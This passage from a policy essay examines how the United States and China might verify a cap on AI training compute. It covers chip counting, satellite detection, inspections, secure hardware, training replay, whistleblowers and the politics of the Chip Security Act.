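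| Inspections | False declarations about a site | Location, layout and equipment | Could start as soon as governments admit inspectors |
| Secure hardware and records | Forbidden work on known chips | Only a verdict if secure; possibly the model itself if not | Years of research |
| Replaying sampled work | False records of training | Code, data and weights, to the computers that do the checking | Needs computers both sides trust |
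| Whistleblowers | Anything the staff know about | Whatever the informant passes on | Could start soon, with uncertain results |

#### Counting chips

Only a few companies can make the best AI chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the most advanced machines for printing chips. Inspectors could record each chip at the factory and later visit a random sample to check whether the chips are where their owners say.

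Inspectors are likely to detect missing chips even if they check only a small random sample. Suppose a country has registered a million chips and secretly moved 32,000 of them. Inspectors who look for 100 registered chips chosen at random have a 96% chance of finding at least one missing. If the country needs to move only 5,400, inspectors have to look for about 500 to have a 93% chance.

This works only for chips on the register. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count of 20.2 million leading AI chips worldwide, of which researchers could trace 15.7 million to an owner. They think further work would leave about a million unaccounted for, and a forbidden training run would need about 3% of those. American officials would also learn little from Taiwan's records about chips that Huawei has made inside China, so they would want inspectors in Chinese factories too.

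#### Looking from outside

A data centre with 10,000 H100s gives off so much heat that it usually needs cooling towers or large chillers, which are unusual on a building of its size. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a computer program that found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample of satellite images and missed all the smaller ones. Small clusters of chips are also hard to identify from power companies' records, because millions of ordinary businesses use as much electricity.

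Intelligence agencies can probably do better than this one open study. But a government that wanted to hide a data centre could put it underground or inside a factory, and Koopmanschap and Barten do not think anyone could rule out a hidden site with between 10,000 and 100,000 chips, a range that includes the 32,000-chip run.

#### Going inside

Scher and Thiergart think physical inspections could begin immediately. Inspectors would count the chips in a data centre and install cameras to show that none leave. Such access can often make up for technology that doesn't exist yet. The visits have to be at short notice, because an owner with a week's warning can move things. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) criticises an American bill for proposing only "periodic" inspections of exported chips.

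Counting chips does not show what they are computing. To address this, Scher and Thiergart particularly favor restricting the connections between groups of chips, a fairly crude measure. For example, 128 chips could exchange data quickly with each other but only slowly with the rest of the building. They could answer users' questions but could not efficiently join thousands of others in a training run. Inspectors would not need to see any code. The restriction might be less effective against training by trial and error, in which models spend much of their time producing answers, as they do for users.

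#### Records that chips sign

A chip could also keep its own records. Baker and colleagues describe secure boot, which lets a chip start only with approved software. That software could sign a certificate recording which code and data produced a model, and inspectors could add up the certificates to see whether a run had exceeded the cap.

But the chip's owner may be a government with excellent engineers and plenty of time to take the chip apart. Baker and colleagues note that in 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security component. Hardware flaws are usually permanent, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that neither meters built into chips nor cryptographic proof that a training run followed the rules is good enough yet for this purpose.

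Devices beside the chips may be easier to trust. They could record samples of the data passing between chips or measure electricity use. Engineers could add some of them to existing data centres. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that one design, a secure processor attached to each AI chip, could be ready in under two years.

#### Replaying the work

During training, a developer regularly saves copies of the model. It could give inspectors these copies with the code and data, and they could rerun randomly chosen stretches of training to check whether each copy leads to the next. If the developer had falsified 50 of 1,000 stretches, rerunning 60 would give inspectors a 95% chance of catching at least one, and would use 6% of the original computing.

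A developer may be able to fake a record that passes this test, so Baker and colleagues recommend further tests for fakes. The developer could also hand over an honest record of one run and leave out another. To detect this, inspectors would compare the declared work with the electricity the chips used. If that comparison had an error of 5%, the owner of a data centre with 100,000 H100s could hide about 6 × 10^25 operations over a year. That is below the 10^26 cap, but six times the limit that Anthropic recommends.

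#### People who know

Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to use. How well they work depends on how many people share the secret and how loyal they are. To use invented figures, if 200 people know about a forbidden training run and each independently has a 1% chance of reporting it within a year, the chance that at least one does is 87%. With 20 people, it is 18%. The number of people who know is likely to fall as AI systems take over more of the research.

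Whistleblowers also need protection from their own governments. Mordechai Vanunu, a technician who revealed details of Israel's nuclear weapons programme to a British newspaper in 1986, spent 18 years in prison. The United States and China would both have to make it legal for their engineers to report violations to a foreign or international body, which would be hard for either to accept. A legal channel only for reporting violations of the cap would be easier to accept.

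Baker and colleagues judge a verification system by the part that is easiest to get around, because a country that wants to cheat will look for it. Excellent monitoring of known chips is of little use if the country has a secret data centre.

### Checks that give away secrets

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that monitoring is the main obstacle to arms control. A country has to reveal enough to convince its rival that it is complying, but what it reveals may also help the rival defeat it. If no form of monitoring is both convincing and safe, two countries may keep arming even though a deal would leave both better off.

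One of their cases is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. UN inspectors needed to get into sensitive places to find hidden weapons, and the Iraqi government feared that the United States would learn how to attack it. The fear was reasonable. In 1999 reporters revealed that American intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on Iraqi communications.

Inspecting AI laboratories carries a risk that inspecting missiles does not, because an inspector could copy a model's weights, the most valuable secret in AI, and take them home. Chinese inspectors in an American laboratory could also learn about training methods that the United States is trying to keep from China, and American inspectors in China could learn which companies supply the army. Even a list of data centres could help an enemy choose targets, though Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told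 each other where their nuclear bases were.

The trade-off can block a deal. Suppose, using invented figures, that a cap both countries keep is worth 20 points to each. Compared with keeping the cap, a secret run would gain a country 30 points if it succeeded and lose it 20 if it was caught. The country then does better on average by cheating if the chance of getting caught is below 60%.

| Type of monitoring | Chance of catching a cheat | Cost of lost secrets | Result |
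|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites and declarations | 25% | 2 | Cheating pays, so neither trusts the cap |
| Inspectors with full access | 90% | 25 | Nobody cheats, but the secrets cost more than the cap is worth |
| Sealed computers that report only a verdict | 70% | 6 | Nobody cheats, and each country gains 14 |

Much of the technical research is meant to make the last row possible. The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency tried something similar from 1996 to 2002, when their nuclear engineers worked on a detector that would measure the plutonium in a sealed container and show inspectors only a green or red light. Inspectors would learn whether the container held what its owner had declared, but nothing about the weapon's design.

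One technique is confidential computing, in which a chip runs a program that both sides have approved without revealing either side's data to the other. The developer supplies an encrypted model, the inspector supplies an encrypted test, and the chip releases only the result. Baker and colleagues report that Britain's AI Security Institute has tried this in a pilot project with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that works on privacy technology. The pilot is a promising start, but its partners wanted it to work, while a rival's spies would be trying to break the system.

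Baker and colleagues also describe a "trusted cluster", a small set of computers for replaying work. The inspecting country supplies and guards the machines, so it knows that they are running its tests. The other country controls the room, blocks radio signals and searches people as they leave to make sure its model stays inside. This depends more on walls and guards, which rival governments know how to use, than on perfect chips.

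### When a check looks like a weapon

The proposals for checking AI chips that have gone furthest in practice come from the US Congress and are meant to enforce American export controls. Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to stop smugglers from taking advanced chips to China. Its best-known idea is to check where chips are located. A server in a known place sends a chip a message, and the chip signs a reply with a secret key. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply that returns within 10 milliseconds must have come from less than 1,500 kilometres from the server. A chip can seem farther away by delaying its reply, but it cannot seem closer unless somebody extracts its key and uses it to reply from somewhere nearer the server.

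A location check does not reveal what a chip is computing and cannot switch it off. But to a Chinese buyer, the check means that an American company has put something in the chip that reports to a foreign server and that the buyer cannot fully examine. American experts have often discussed location checks together with ways to disable chips, and four of the eight sets of proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include kill switches.

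On July 31, 2025, about two weeks after Washington said it would allow Nvidia to sell the H20 to China again, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned the company. The regulator cited the American lawmakers' calls for tracking features and said that experts had described Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology as mature. It asked Nvidia for an explanation and documents. Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors for remote access or control. In August, Yuyuantantian said the H20 was unsafe.

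The regulator published no evidence of a backdoor, and China had another reason to discourage companies from buying the H20, since it wanted them to buy Chinese chips. But the bill was public, so Beijing did not have to invent the threat. The United States has similarly restricted Huawei's network equipment for fear of what the Chinese government might do with it, without publishing proof of a deliberate backdoor.

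In March 2026, a House committee passed a revised version of the bill that would let the Commerce Department choose among several methods, including inspections and location signals. The chip industry's trade association called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster says Nvidia's staff told him privately that they could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). His account suggests that the technology is workable, but it may also make Chinese officials more suspicious, even though being able to add tracking doesn't mean a company has done so.

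By early December Congress was preparing to put the bill into its annual defence package. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the package would also bar Nvidia from selling China its stronger Blackwell chips for at least 18 months. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) covered China's objections to the plan in July. If the package passes, Chinese officials will first encounter AI verification technology in a law that denies them chips. An American negotiator who later offers the same technology as a neutral way to check compliance with a treaty will have to overcome that association.

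Some researchers' plans for a treaty could also look like cover for rivalry between states. Several of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared rely partly on export controls to stop countries from secretly stockpiling chips. That makes sense if the controls apply to countries that refuse to join. If they also apply to China after it joins, the treaty will look like the existing American export controls with inspections added.

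### Hardware that both sides build

If the United States and China both installed the same meter beside their chips, a hidden way to switch off Chinese chips could switch off American ones too, so American engineers would have their own reason to look for it. Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides use the same design, keep it as simple as possible, publish it, and perhaps develop it together. Each side could watch the other's devices being made and take apart a random sample.

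Such a device should probably sit outside the AI chip, because engineers can examine a simple meter far more thoroughly than a processor with tens of billions of transistors. It should also be kept off the internet, so that nobody can send it a secret command or use it to smuggle out a model. Visitors would collect its records by hand. The two governments would do better to start with a device that only measures. If they wanted one that could also stop a forbidden run, they could require both governments to approve the command, a safeguard of the kind Baker and colleagues recommend.

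Joint work would leave some suspicion. An engineer might hide a flaw in a published design, and each government would fear that the other had found one and kept quiet. American engineers might also need export licences to work on secure hardware with Chinese colleagues. But both sides could examine these devices, whereas Pakistan could not examine the locks it suspected of containing a kill switch. If they found something wrong, they could disagree about a particular component instead of about each other's intentions.

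A company could begin testing verification before any treaty. Anthropic has already committed to embedded evaluators, and it could let engineers from a neutral country attach meters to part of one of its data centres and publish the results. These would show whether the meters slow the chips down and how large their errors are. Researchers now have to estimate both.

### The four questions

A cap would restrict both countries equally on paper, but not necessarily in practice. The United States could easily offer a cap of 10^26 operations, since most recent Claude models already fall below it. A lower cap would restrict American companies more, and it might restrict a Chinese company with less efficient methods even more. Beijing would also object if the cap froze an American lead, since existing models would stay in use. Location checks on exported chips, by contrast, do not restrict American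 developers.

Accepting inspections is one of the better costly signals because a government that plans to break the cap risks being caught. One that plans to keep it risks only its other secrets, and the better researchers protect those, the fewer innocent reasons a government has to refuse. Some companies have already made sacrifices. McCandlish admits that publishing Anthropic's training figures puts the company at a competitive disadvantage, and 机器之心 reports that in November Amodei announced a delay of at least six weeks in pretraining its next frontier model. Beijing cannot confirm the figures or the delay, but a meter on the right data centre would let it.

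How well two rival countries could verify limits on AI training depends on the size of the violation. With current methods, they could probably detect a forbidden training run on 100,000 chips and would have a fair chance of detecting one on 32,000. They would have little chance of finding 5,400 chips in a secret building unless someone revealed them. An agreement would therefore need regular reviews, and to last more than a year or two, it would also need rules on chip production. Both countries could start by declaring their largest data centres on the same day, which would avoid the dispute over who reveals what first that helped defeat the Baruch Plan.

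Verified limits are the most practical of these measures for easing a restriction in return for safety. Baker and colleagues suggest that the United States could sell more chips abroad if it could verify how buyers used them, instead of banning sales to whole countries. Washington could promise a Chinese data centre a set number of chips for as long as jointly built meters showed it was keeping to the cap. Because the meters would measure use continuously, Washington would not have to take China's word, and Beijing would know exactly what it had to do to keep the chips. The bills now before Congress include the checks but, as reported, do not offer chips in return for compliance.
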